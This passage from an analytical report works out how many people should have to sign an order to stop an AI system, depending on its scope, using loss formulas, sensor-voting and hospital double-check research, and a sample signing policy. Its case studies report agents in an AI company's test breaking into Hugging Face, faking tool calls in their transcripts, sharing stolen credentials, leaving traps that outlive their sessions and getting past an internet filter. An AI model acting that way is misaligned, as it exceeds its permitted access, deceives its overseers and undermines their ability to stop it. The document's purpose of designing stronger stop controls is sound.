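| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | The compromised copy of Artifactory; OpenAI also paused some tests | Testing resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt copy |
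| 12 July, about 01:30 | Unknown | A large share of the agents, including all eleven main coordinators of the attack | The other agents, and their access to Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | The agents' access to its systems | The agents themselves, inside OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's incident responders | All ExploitGym runs, then outbound network access from the test environment | Other work with the same model |
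| 23–29 July | OpenAI | The model and its relatives; a last overlooked version stopped on 29 July | OpenAI's other models |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it or who was running it. It could not order anyone to end a session, so it locked the intruder out of its systems. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym six days later, and only because of a separate alert about agents attacking its infrastructure.

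The delay that day allowed further harm. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. Between those times, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 entries from the company's store of passwords and keys, gained full control of a server and created a new administrator account. At Hugging Face a week earlier, agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. In a case like this, a stop that comes half a day late may prevent very little harm, so H has to be estimated for a particular moment.

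### Whether stopping sessions could have sufficed

To end the roughly 700 attacking sessions individually, OpenAI would first have had to find them among tens of thousands of agents. METR's investigators needed six days on site and about $400,000 in computing credits to work out what had happened, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another, so an engineer deciding session by session would have been working from partly false records.

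Ending an agent's session also left its discoveries in place. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent then directed hundreds of others. Another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone. Agents also set traps that reported to the board after the agents themselves had stopped running.

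Something close to a mass session stop happened, apparently by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents exited at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. The attack slowed but did not end. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Late on the 12th, agents connected to Hugging Face's private network, and early the next morning they downloaded its source code.

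This evidence is imperfect. The count for 12 July includes the ninety minutes before the agents exited, and METR thinks interest was also falling because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Even so, the remaining agents did serious damage after losing every main coordinator. Stopping the right sessions early might have slowed the attack, but probably would not have ended it while the board and the stolen credentials remained available.

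Withdrawing the model would not have been enough either. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found decryption material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. Someone had to clear out the store as well as stop the agents using it.

The most promising scope was the ExploitGym test together with Artifactory, which falls between a session and a model on the ladder. OpenAI came close to stopping both on 5 July but restarted testing two days later. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and an agent had reached the public internet by 00:06. The stop may have had the right scope, but it was too short. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not yet know about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders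 below them had found it more than a week earlier. A longer pause might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI's agents had also reached the internet during other work in May.

The harm from such a pause looks small. ExploitGym was an internal test with no customers depending on it, so stopping it would mostly have wasted computing and delayed research, even though the stop would have covered tens of thousands of agents. It would have been sensible to let one on-call engineer authorize it. Stopping the hospital's one account should require a higher tier of authorization than stopping all of those agents.

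But a low quorum would not have been enough. On 27 June the on-call staff knew that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, and they still advised against stopping the run. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the staff were waiting for another signature. They seem to have underestimated D. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation and who may pause or restart the affected work.

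### OpenAI's pause in September

In September OpenAI chose a much wider stop. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) links the pause to agents that had probed U.S. government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

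One agent querying a chatbot did far less harm than 700 agents breaking into a company, yet it led to a broader stop. That makes sense if OpenAI was responding to what the incident implied about its other runs. If one agent can get past a filter, others behind similar filters may be able to do the same, and stopping only the first run leaves the others running. H then covers the harm that all such agents might do, and p is the chance that at least one of them does harm.

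The pause also had a different boundary from those in the example ladder. OpenAI's wording covered "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", so a model could still answer questions in text while being unable to run code or call outside services. A stop that removes only the dangerous ability can greatly reduce D while keeping much of the service available, so C may be lower than the stop's wide scope suggests. How much lower depends on what users need, since a hospital whose agent has to look up prescriptions would lose nearly everything, while someone asking for a recipe might not notice a difference.

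Much of the harm from this pause presumably fell on OpenAI's own research, so it is a weak model for stopping a service that others rely on. A company weighing its own lost time against harm to strangers needs less outside agreement than one cutting off a hospital. A company that pauses its own research also has a reason to resume early, since its competitors keep working.

### Parisel's formal blast radius

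The term "blast radius" also has a mathematical definition, and a company that already calculates it might be tempted to use the result to choose a tier. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, uses it to study how the permissions of several agents can combine. He arranges everything an organization owns in a tree, with the whole organization at the top, departments below it and individual databases and tools further down. The blast radius between two actions depends on how far up the tree one has to go to find a unit containing both:

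blast radius = F × 2^−(2k + 1)

Here k is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with k = 0 for the whole organization. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data and controls between the two resources. If one action is in a hospital's pharmacy and another is in its finance office, the smallest unit containing both is the whole hospital, so k = 0 and the blast radius is between 0.5 and 1. For actions on two different pharmacy databases, that unit is the pharmacy, so k = 1 and the blast radius is between 0.125 and 0.25. For two actions on the same database, the blast radius is zero.

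Reading a patient's prescription and deleting the entire prescription database therefore have a blast radius of zero between them, if both actions concern the same database. Parisel says explicitly that the number measures distance within the organization, not the severity of an operation. It cannot stand in for C or D because it leaves out how many patients need the database, whether paper records exist and how long an outage would last. It also leaves out everyone outside the organization, so drivers at Nayara's filling stations would not appear in Microsoft's tree.

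Parisel's work is more useful for finding agents that may have to stop together. He draws a link from one agent to another when the first can write something the second can read, or when the two can communicate directly, provided their combined reach exceeds a threshold set by the organization. If a faulty agent has links to twelve others, an order that names only that agent may be too narrow.

The OpenAI agents would have been hard to catch this way. They wrote messages using only the permissions needed to install software, so an inventory that listed Artifactory as read-only for them would have shown no link between them. Even a correct inventory might have missed them, because their sandboxes were in the same research environment and the distance between them could have fallen below a threshold meant for links between departments. A company can use the method to check which agents an order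 should name, but it still has to ask the hospital how long its pharmacists can manage by hand.

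## From expected harm to quorum size

In the invented hospital example, wrongly stopping the agent that checks drug orders costs $43,000 (C), and failing to stop it in time has an expected cost of $100,000 (D). To decide how many people should have to approve the stop, the AI company also needs to know how often each signer would approve a stop that should not happen, and how often each would respond in time to one that should.

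### The loss formula

Suppose any k of n signers can authorize a stop. Let F(k) be the chance that at least k of them would approve a wrongful order, and A(k) the chance that at least k approve a justified order in time. The expected loss is:

L(k) = C × F(k) + D × (1 − A(k))

The first term covers wrongful stops and the second covers late ones. Raising k shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The best quorum size is the k that minimizes their sum.

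If the signers are equally reliable and decide independently, both chances come from the binomial formula, which also gives the chance of three or more heads in five coin tosses. When each signer has a chance q of approving a wrongful order:

F(k) = the sum, for j from k to n, of [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

A(k) has the same form, with q replaced by a, the chance that a signer approves a justified order in time.

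This example has five signers, with q = 2% and a = 70%. The chance that none of them would approve a wrongful order is 0.98^5, or 90.4%. The chance that exactly one would is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98^4, or 9.2%. The chance that two or more would, F(2), is therefore 0.38%. In the table, D is fixed at $100,000 and C varies.

| Quorum | F(k) | A(k) | Loss if C = $10,000 | Loss if C = $100,000 | Loss if C = $10 million |
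|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 9.6% | 99.8% | **$1,204** | $9,851 | $961,035 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.38% | 96.9% | $3,116 | **$3,462** | $41,502 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 83.7% | $16,309 | $16,316 | **$17,084** |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 52.8% | $47,178 | $47,178 | $47,186 |
| 5-of-5 | almost zero | 16.8% | $83,193 | $83,193 | $83,193 |

One signer is best when D is ten times C, two when C and D are equal, and three when C is a hundred times D. Requiring all five is a poor choice in every column, because the chance that all five would respond in time is only about one in six.

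An extra signature is worth requiring only if it prevents more loss from wrongful stops than it adds from late ones. Raising the quorum from k to k + 1 blocks both wrongful orders that exactly k people would sign and justified orders that exactly k people would approve in time. With these reliabilities, two signers beat one once C exceeds about 0.31 × D, three beat two once C exceeds 35 × D, and four beat three only once C exceeds about 4,000 × D. Each threshold is about 114 times the last, so a designer can work with very rough estimates. For example, two signers are best if C is anywhere between D and 30 × D.

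For the hospital, C is 0.43 × D, so two signers are best, with an expected loss of about $3,240 against $4,370 for one. That is a close call, and if D were $150,000 one signer would do better. (Strictly, a stop can be wrongful only if the alarm is false, so C should be multiplied by the chance of that. At the hospital it is 95%, and two signers remain the best choice.)

The recipe chatbot had a C of only $5,000. If an alarm about it has a D of $100, C is fifty times D, and the formula gives three signers, one more than for the hospital. A late stop does so little harm that the company can wait for a third opinion. But the third signature saves less than $6 per order, and the formula leaves out the cost of waking someone up, so a sensible company would require only two.

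### Why a wider stop may not need more signers

Suppose the faulty drug-checking agent runs in 1,000 hospitals instead of one, and C and D are both 1,000 times larger. Every L(k) is then also 1,000 times larger, so the best quorum is still two signers. A wider scope does not by itself justify a higher quorum when the pool of signers stays the same.

This is a problem for the example ladder, which requires five of nine signers to withdraw a model. If those nine were as reliable as the five above, 5-of-9 would be the best quorum only when a wrongful withdrawal did over 4,000 times as much harm as the expected harm of delay. A designer could still defend this quorum by arguing that executives understand the technical evidence less well than engineers do. If each signer had a 10% chance of approving a wrongful withdrawal, 5-of-9 would be the best choice once C exceeded about ten times D.

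Widening a stop can also raise C faster than D. For example, withdrawing Claude Fable 5 from Americans as well as foreign nationals increased the harm of the stop without further reducing the danger the order concerned. If a fault affects two customers and the only way to stop service to them is to stop it for 1,000, C covers all 1,000 while D still covers two.

A wide stop is also a more attractive target. Few outsiders would steal a key to end one session, but a competitor or a hostile government might want to take a whole model offline. The formula allows for one possible wrongful order per alarm. If attackers try a hundred times as often, the first term should be a hundred times larger, which can raise the best quorum from two to three even if C and D are equal.

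Third, a larger pool of signers can reduce the expected loss. Suppose C and D are equal and the company expands the pool from five people to nine. The best quorum rises from two to three, and the expected loss falls from about 3.5% of C to 0.5%. If C is $100,000, that saves about $3,000 per alarm, which may not cover the cost of keeping four more people on call. If C is $100 million, it saves about $3 million. A company may therefore reasonably require more signatures for a wide stop because the saving can justify a larger pool, although the share of signers who must agree falls from 40% to 33%.

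The time available can matter more than any of this. Suppose C and D are equal for an order of a given scope. If the decision must be made at three in the morning, when each of the five signers has only a 40% chance of responding in time, a quorum of one is best. If the same order can wait until everyone is at work, when each has a 95% chance of responding, a quorum of three is best.

### Committees whose members differ

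*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) addresses a more general form of this problem. It derives the best rule for a committee of a given size that must choose between two options. A k-of-n quorum is a special case in which every vote carries the same weight.

If signers differ in reliability, their votes should carry different weights. For independent signers, the best rule multiplies the following numbers:

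- for each signer who approves, the chance that they would approve a justified stop divided by the chance that they would approve a wrongful one;
- for each signer who does not, the chance of their not approving a justified stop divided by the chance of their not approving a wrongful one.

The stop should go ahead if the product exceeds C/D. For the original five signers, each approval contributes a factor of 0.70/0.02, or 35, and each missing approval contributes a factor of 0.30/0.98, or about 0.31. The product is about 0.31 with one approval and four missing, and about 35 with two approvals and three missing. The best quorum changed at these two values of C/D.

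Now suppose that one signer is an engineer who reads the logs and has an 80% chance of approving a justified stop in time and a 1% chance of approving a wrongful one. Another is a lawyer with a 50% chance of approving a justified stop in time and a 5% chance of approving a wrongful one. On a logarithmic scale, the signers' contributions add up like votes, and the engineer's vote should weigh about twice as much as the lawyer's. A company could approximate this by requiring approval from either one engineer or two other signers.

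The weights apply only to the question that produced the figures, so they would undervalue a lawyer who is there to judge contracts rather than faults. A company would also need many drills to estimate each person's reliability well enough to justify complicated weights, and people may misread those weights in an emergency. Equal votes are probably good enough among people who do similar jobs.

### Shutdown sensors in factories

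Chemical plants and refineries face a similar choice, with sensors in place of signers. The sensors detect dangerous pressure or heat, and a control system shuts the process down when enough of them raise an alarm. In a "two-out-of-three" arrangement, any two of three sensors can cause a shutdown. The factors that Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) advises engineers to consider when choosing an arrangement are roughly those in L(k): how the equipment fails, how much safety the process needs, and how often false shutdowns would occur and with what consequences.

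Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* collects several definitions of "spurious trip," the term for a false shutdown. One covers only an unintended shutdown of the process, while another also covers the false activation of a single component. Applied to stop orders, the first would count only a wrongful stop, while the second would also count one mistaken signature.

PTQ (2024), a magazine for refinery engineers, gives simplified formulas for both kinds of failure. In the table, d is the yearly rate at which a sensor fails silently, s is the yearly rate at which it raises a false alarm, and T is the time between tests in years. The numbers are based on assumed values of d = 0.02, s = 0.01 and T = 1.

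| Arrangement | Chance of failing to shut down when needed | Example | Spurious trips per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | dT/2 | 1% | s | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | (dT)²/3 | 0.013% | 2s | 0.02 |
| Two-out-of-two | dT | 2% | 2s²/(3s + 2/T) | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three | (dT)² | 0.04% | 6s²/(5s + 2/T) | 0.0003 |

Adding a second sensor and letting either one trigger a shutdown makes missed shutdowns much rarer but doubles the spurious trips. Requiring both sensors to agree makes spurious trips much rarer but doubles the missed shutdowns. Requiring two out of three to agree makes both errors rarer than with a single sensor, but it takes two more sensors. PTQ warns engineers to use these formulas only to compare arrangements, not to design a real plant.

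The test interval matters because a silent failure lasts until someone finds it. Groot (2025) explains in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* that this takes half the interval on average, so the chance of an undetected failure in one sensor is dT/2. Signers can fail silently too. If an engineer changes her phone number in March and the company next tests its call list in September, she is unreachable for six months while the records still list five signers. Testing the list every month would shorten such gaps without changing the quorum.

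These simple formulas assume that the sensors fail separately. Groot adds a term for failures with a common cause, such as one batch of bad parts or one flooded cabinet. If P is the chance that a single sensor fails when needed and b is the fraction of its dangerous failures that have a common cause, the chance for one-out-of-two becomes approximately:

(4/3) × P² + b × P

With P at 1% and no common causes, the chance is 0.013%. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, it rises more than eightfold, to 0.11%, and nearly all of that comes from the common-cause term. The effect also depends on the voting arrangement, so the method in SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* multiplies that term by a different factor for each arrangement.

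### Signers who fail together

Five signers' approvals may not be independent. A manager who wants a customer cut off may supervise three of the signers. All five may use the same phone app, so that one software flaw lets a thief approve orders as all five. A junior engineer may sign because the head of security already has. All five may also read the same two-line summary, which names the wrong customer.

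Suppose each of the original five signers still has a 2% chance of approving a wrongful order, but a quarter of that chance comes from causes that would mislead all five at once. F(2) nearly doubles, from 0.38% to 0.72%, and F(3) rises from 0.008% to 0.50%, about 65 times as high. Even a 5-of-5 rule leaves at least a 0.5% chance of a wrongful order. With C at $10 million and D at $100,000, requiring three signatures is still best, but the expected loss rises from about $17,000 to $67,000. A third signature is now justified only if C exceeds 61 × D, up from 35 × D.

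Late stops can also share a common cause. If the paging service is down 5% of the time and the company has no other way to reach anyone, at least 5% of justified stops will be late, even under a quorum of one. The calculation that assumed independence put that figure at 0.24%. A second paging service would reduce late stops more than any change to k.

### What hospitals have learned from second signatures

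There is little evidence on how well people co-sign AI stop orders, but hospitals have for decades required two nurses to check certain medicines. This double-check works much like a 2-of-2 quorum for giving a drug. A second nurse who overlooks a wrong dose makes the same kind of mistake as a second signer who approves a wrongful stop.

The largest set of observations comes from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

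Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The check was "primed" in 92.5% of these cases, meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, and missing or incomplete in 6.5%. The two nurses checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. Records of completed checks would have shown high compliance, but the required checks had no significant association with fewer errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.21, which is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth.

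Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when the policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a real doubt. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, and nurses may have had more time on those occasions, so the checks may not have caused the difference. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

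Priming is easy to do by accident. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe, says it contains five units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it. According to ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, the second person should instead work out the dose separately, without knowing the first result. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners regarded independence as essential, and three-quarters preferred to check together. An engineer who messages a colleague, "Customer 4471 has gone rogue, please approve the stop", primes her in the same way.

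Double checking looks more effective in experiments than in the observations on the wards. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had emergency and critical-care nurses treat a simulated patient with sepsis and planted errors for them to find. ISMP reports that pairs of nurses caught 33% of the dosing errors, compared with 9% for nurses working alone, and 100% of the wrong-vial errors, compared with 54%.

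Two nurses who each independently catch 9% of errors would together catch about 17%, so these pairs did better than the independence formula predicts. They also beat its prediction of 79% for the vials. Chance could explain the differences, but talking to a colleague may also help people notice things that neither would have noticed alone. The pairs still missed two-thirds of the dosing errors, so a second signer can improve detection and still be a weak safeguard against mistakes that are hard to spot.

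Other results vary widely. ISMP cites studies in which double-checks caught 95% of errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed thirteen studies and rated three as good. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that two checkers were better than one.

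The cause of a mistake may explain some of this variation. ISMP Canada distinguishes errors that arise in one person's mind from errors caused by the task or the display. A colleague is unlikely to repeat a nurse's multiplication slip, but they may both misread a label that makes a decimal point hard to see. A second signer should therefore be good at catching a customer number that an engineer mistyped, but much worse at noticing that a dashboard shows everyone the wrong customer.

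Nurses also have understandable reasons to treat the second check as a formality. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed fourteen studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse hindered double-checking. They also cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, and that nurses deliberately skip checks they consider low-risk. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, one nurse saw no need to recheck an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

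A second signer who copies the first provides less protection than an independent one but causes just as much delay. Under a 2-of-2 quorum, if each signer independently approves 2% of wrongful orders, both will approve 0.04% of them. If the second signer copies the other's decision half the time and decides independently the rest, that rises to about 1%, roughly 25 times as high. If she always copies, it is 2%, the same as with one signer.

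A nurse who checks drugs every day may grow bored, whereas a signer may see two real stop orders in a year. Signers should therefore have less trouble with boredom than nurses do, but more with inexperience. Specific questions may help with inexperience. In another simulation that ISMP cites, a checklist with instructions to verify the patient's identity raised nurses' detection of wrong-patient errors from 15% to 80%. A stop form could similarly ask each signer to look up the customer's name instead of asking only whether they approve.

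### A stop button that nobody pressed

If any one signer can order a stop, adding signers should make a late stop less likely, but the February 2026 escalator death at Davis station in Somerville is a reason not to rely on that. More than a dozen people passed the trapped man, Steven McCluskey, in the 22 minutes after his fall, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on reporting by NBC Boston and the Boston Globe. Two of them briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the stop button before a transit employee arrived.

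Accounts differ on when anyone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called the emergency number after about 18 minutes, but Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived. Either way, someone could have pressed the button long before the first call.

In the terms of the loss formula, this was at least a 1-of-12 quorum. If each of twelve passers-by had independently had a 70% chance of pressing the button, the chance of nobody pressing it would have been about one in two million. Even at 20% each, it would have been only 7%. So either very few of these people were at all likely to press it, or they influenced one another. Some may not have realized how serious the situation was, some may not have known they were allowed to stop the machine, and some may have taken other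 people's calm as a sign that help was coming. We can't tell from the video which of these explanations is right.

One death can't show how often people fail to use such buttons, because a prompt stop seldom makes the news. Perez cites research that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. On 31 July a woman fell on the same escalator and it caught her clothing, but another rider pressed the button and she escaped with a hand injury. The transit authority praised the rider and said that any member of the public may stop an escalator, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider was directly ahead of her. That person may have felt more responsible than someone on the stairs nearby, and publicity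 about the first accident may have taught riders what the button was for.

At an AI company, giving employees permission to stop an agent is therefore a poor substitute for making it someone's duty. Suppose twelve employees may each end a session, but each has a 5% chance of acting because they assume someone else will. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 46%. A single engineer on duty who acts 70% of the time is more likely to stop the session. The company can keep all twelve as signers, but it should name one who has to respond.

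### Three ways to relate signers to scope

A company could require one signer at every scope, more signers as scope widens, or fewer for the widest emergencies. Each can be right, depending on how C and D grow with scope. The example below uses invented figures to compare a stop that reaches one customer with one that reaches 1,000. It assumes that the five signers from the loss formula decide independently.

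| Situation | C and D for one customer | Best quorum | C and D for 1,000 customers | Best quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer has the same urgent fault | $10,000 and $50,000 | 1-of-5 | $10 million and $50 million | 1-of-5 |
| Two customers have the fault, but the company can't tell which | $10,000 and $50,000 | 1-of-5 | $10 million and $100,000 | 3-of-5 |
| A minor fault becomes dangerous once it spreads between customers | $10,000 and $10,000 | 2-of-5 | $10 million and $100 million | 1-of-5 |

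#### One signer at every scope

A single signer works best when delay is dangerous and mistakes are easy to undo, as with OpenAI's ExploitGym test. That person also has no second signer to wait for or defer to. MuleSoft's published procedure already lets one authorized user quarantine an agent. Extending that power to every scope is much riskier, because anyone who stole one engineer's key could then take an entire model offline. Single-signer authority is easiest to defend if restoring service takes minutes and customers' work can resume where it left off.

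#### More signers as scope widens

This scheme suits stops that reach far beyond the fault, and wide stops that attackers would want to trigger. It also suits problems that do harm slowly. If a model has given slightly biased loan advice for a year, a few more hours will seldom matter, and a company that plans to withdraw it everywhere has time to consult people who know which customers have no alternative.

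No standards body or large AI developer seems to have published a rule like this. The calculations above give more support to raising the quorum from one signer to two or three of five than to raising it to five of nine. The medication studies suggest that a company should make its second signer independent before it adds a third.

#### An easier bar for the widest emergencies

A larger stop can justify requiring less agreement, because some faults become far more dangerous as they spread. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared stolen credentials and instructions, so each new agent could build on the work of the others. In such a case D can grow faster than C, and a company that needs five signatures for its widest stop will be slowest to act when speed matters most. Requiring less agreement is safer if the stop expires unless a larger group confirms it, because this limits how long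 a mistaken stop lasts.

This scheme relies on a person to declare the emergency, because a computer can check that an order names every customer but not that a disaster is about to happen. If a signer can reduce the number of signatures required just by claiming an emergency, the broadest power in the company will also be the easiest to abuse. A designer can require someone else to confirm the claim, ideally from separate evidence. That person is in effect a second signer, so the company will have to make sure it can reach her quickly.

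## How a graded stop order is written, signed and checked

A rule that a customer stop needs two signers works only if a computer can determine what an order would stop and who has approved it. It can't determine either from a message reading "cut off the rental people, they're refunding everyone".

Legislation offers little help with wording a stop order. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again. The order and policy below are therefore invented examples. Most of their signing mechanisms come from specifications for payments, certificates and software updates.

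### A customer-level order

Suppose several AI agents at a car-rental chain, customer 4471, share a faulty access token and are paying refunds to the wrong people. At 14:05 an engineer at the AI company drafts an order to stop everything the chain runs.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Order number and policy version | Order 917, under policy 12 |
| Action | Refuse all requests to models; keep the logs |
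| Type of scope | Customer |
| Exact targets | Accounts 4471-A (bought directly) and 4471-B (bought through a cloud company) |
| Model version | All versions |
| Maximum number of targets | 2 accounts |
| Start | On the last required approval, if it comes before 15:00 UTC |
| Expiry | 18:20 UTC |

The order lists account numbers because two customers may have similar names, and it lists both accounts because an order that named only the first would leave the second working. It covers all model versions because the chain's programs may switch to an older model when the newest one rejects their requests. An order to withdraw a model needs an exact version number instead, since a label such as "latest" may point to a different model by the time the order takes effect.

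The maximum protects against unexpected entries in the company's own records. If a colleague had just registered account 4471-A as a reseller with 300 other firms beneath it, the same order would cut off all 300 without a maximum, but with a maximum of two, the checking program sends the order back. An agent that starts copies of itself could exceed the maximum and so block an agent-level order to stop it. In that case, the program should stop every copy on the approved list and ask for further approval to stop the rest.

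An order that nobody completes by 15:00 lapses, since the facts may have changed by then. The stop's expiry matters even more than this deadline. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes a design for certificates that grant permissions, in which a certificate without an end date lasts forever. With that default, an engineer who left one box blank would turn a four-hour stop into a permanent one, so the program should reject any order that lacks an expiry. A fixed expiry is also risky, because service returns at 18:20 even if nobody has replaced the token. The program could warn the signers an hour earlier, while they still have time to approve an extension.

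The order number prevents anyone from submitting the same signed order again next week.

### Checking the order

The checking program takes the order through nine steps:

1. Resolve the targets. It looks up both accounts in the company's directory and finds four agents that use them, for bookings, refunds, email and pricing. The signers see this list.
2. Count the targets. There are two accounts, which is within the maximum.
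3. Estimate the blast radius. From usage records, it puts C, the cost of a wrongful stop, at about $9,000 for four hours.
4. Assign the tier. A customer stop belongs to tier 2, and a C of $9,000 also falls in tier 2. If the two differed, the higher tier would apply.
5. Look up the required roles and quorum. Tier 2 requires two of five signers, one of them an incident lead and the other from security.
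6. Verify the signatures. Each signer's device signs a digital fingerprint of the complete order. The program computes the fingerprint again and confirms that two different eligible people signed it.
7. Check the cumulative limit. Under the policy, each signer may help to stop five customers in 24 hours, because many narrow orders can add up to a wide one. This is the second that day for both signers.
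8. Execute the order. The program resolves the targets once more, in case the accounts have changed since 14:05, and then blocks both accounts' keys at the company's gateway and at the cloud company.
9. Report the result. The signers and the customer receive the time of the stop, the accounts it reached and a list of anything that may still be running, such as refunds that the payment company had already accepted.

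The third step is the weakest because C depends on facts that the company may not have. The hypothetical hospital with the drug-checking agent is also a single customer, but its C of $43,000 would move its order up to tier 3 under the policy below. The program can assign that tier only if somebody has recorded what the hospital uses the agent for.

The fourth step also leaves out D, the expected harm from a late stop. A hospital agent approving dangerous doses would keep running while the company looked for a third signer. The policy below therefore lets signers from the next lower tier impose the stop for 30 minutes.

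The sixth step can be annoying. Suppose the first signer approves an order that names only one account, and the engineer then notices the second account and adds it. The fingerprint changes, so the first signature no longer counts and the signer has to read the new order and sign again. Without this rule, someone could collect signatures for a harmless order and widen it afterwards.

A stop order needs a register that connects each signing key to a person and a department, so that signatures can be counted correctly. The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates from tampering, requires programs to count only one signature from each key, even if that key appears several times. This stops one key from meeting the quorum by itself. Without the register, however, an engineer with one key on her phone and another on her laptop could still count as two signers.

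### A sample policy for all five rungs

The policy that the program applied to customer 4471 could look like this:

```
POLICY 12

session   -> tier 1
agent     -> tier 1
customer  -> tier 2
region    -> tier 3
model     -> tier 4

C over $1,000      -> at least tier 2
C over $30,000     -> at least tier 3
C over $1 million  -> at least tier 4
C unknown          -> at least tier 2

tier 1:  1 of 6 on-call engineers
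tier 2:  2 of 5 (3 incident leads, 2 security staff)
         1 from each group
tier 3:  3 of 6 (2 each from operations, security, legal)
         1 from each department
tier 4:  5 of 9 (6 from the company, 3 from outside)
         at least 2 from outside

hold:    signers one tier below may impose the stop
         once, for 30 minutes
limit:   5 customers per signer in 24 hours;
         beyond that, the next tier
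expiry:  required on every order

change this policy:  7 of the 9 tier-4 signers
```

If C is unknown, a session stop moves up to tier 2, so the night engineer at a company that never records estimates could order only a 30-minute hold. This gives the company a reason to make the estimates in advance.

Requiring signers from different groups protects against mistakes and pressure inside one group. A manager who supervises all three incident leads cannot force a customer stop by pressuring them, because one approval has to come from security. But the same requirement makes late stops more likely. Under a plain 2-of-5 rule, a stop is blocked only if four of the five signers are unavailable. If one approval must come from security, it is also blocked whenever both security officers are unavailable.

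The next table assumes that each signer independently has a 70% chance of responding in time, as in the earlier calculations.

| Tier | Unavailable signers needed to block a stop, any mix allowed | With the required mix | Chance of a quorum in time, any mix allowed | With the required mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 93.0% | 75.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 90.1% | 74.9% |

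If approvals must come from the required mix of departments, about a quarter of justified regional and model stops would come too late. Adding a third person to each department in tier 3 would raise the chance that a stop in that tier is approved in time from 75.4% to 92.1%. A company that wants approvals from several departments should put more people on call in each, or accept that the rule suits only orders that can wait.

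### Letting the request determine who must sign

The idea of requiring different signers for larger requests is at least as old as KeyNote, a language for writing permissions that a computer can check. To illustrate it, Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1999), in *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2*, wrote a spending policy for an imaginary company. Its rules combine as follows:

| Who signs | Payments they can approve | When KeyNote asks for a log entry |
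|---|---|---|
| Any one of the vice president and five middle managers | Under $500 | From $100 |
| Any two of those six | Under $1,000 | Never |
| The vice president and one middle manager | Under $7,500 | From $2,500 |
| The chief financial officer alone | Under $10,000 | Never |

Two middle managers can together approve a $550 payment, but a $5,500 payment needs one middle manager and the vice president. The largest payments need only one signature, from someone more senior. A stop policy could similarly let one head of safety sign in place of two incident leads, but her key would then be a more attractive target for thieves.

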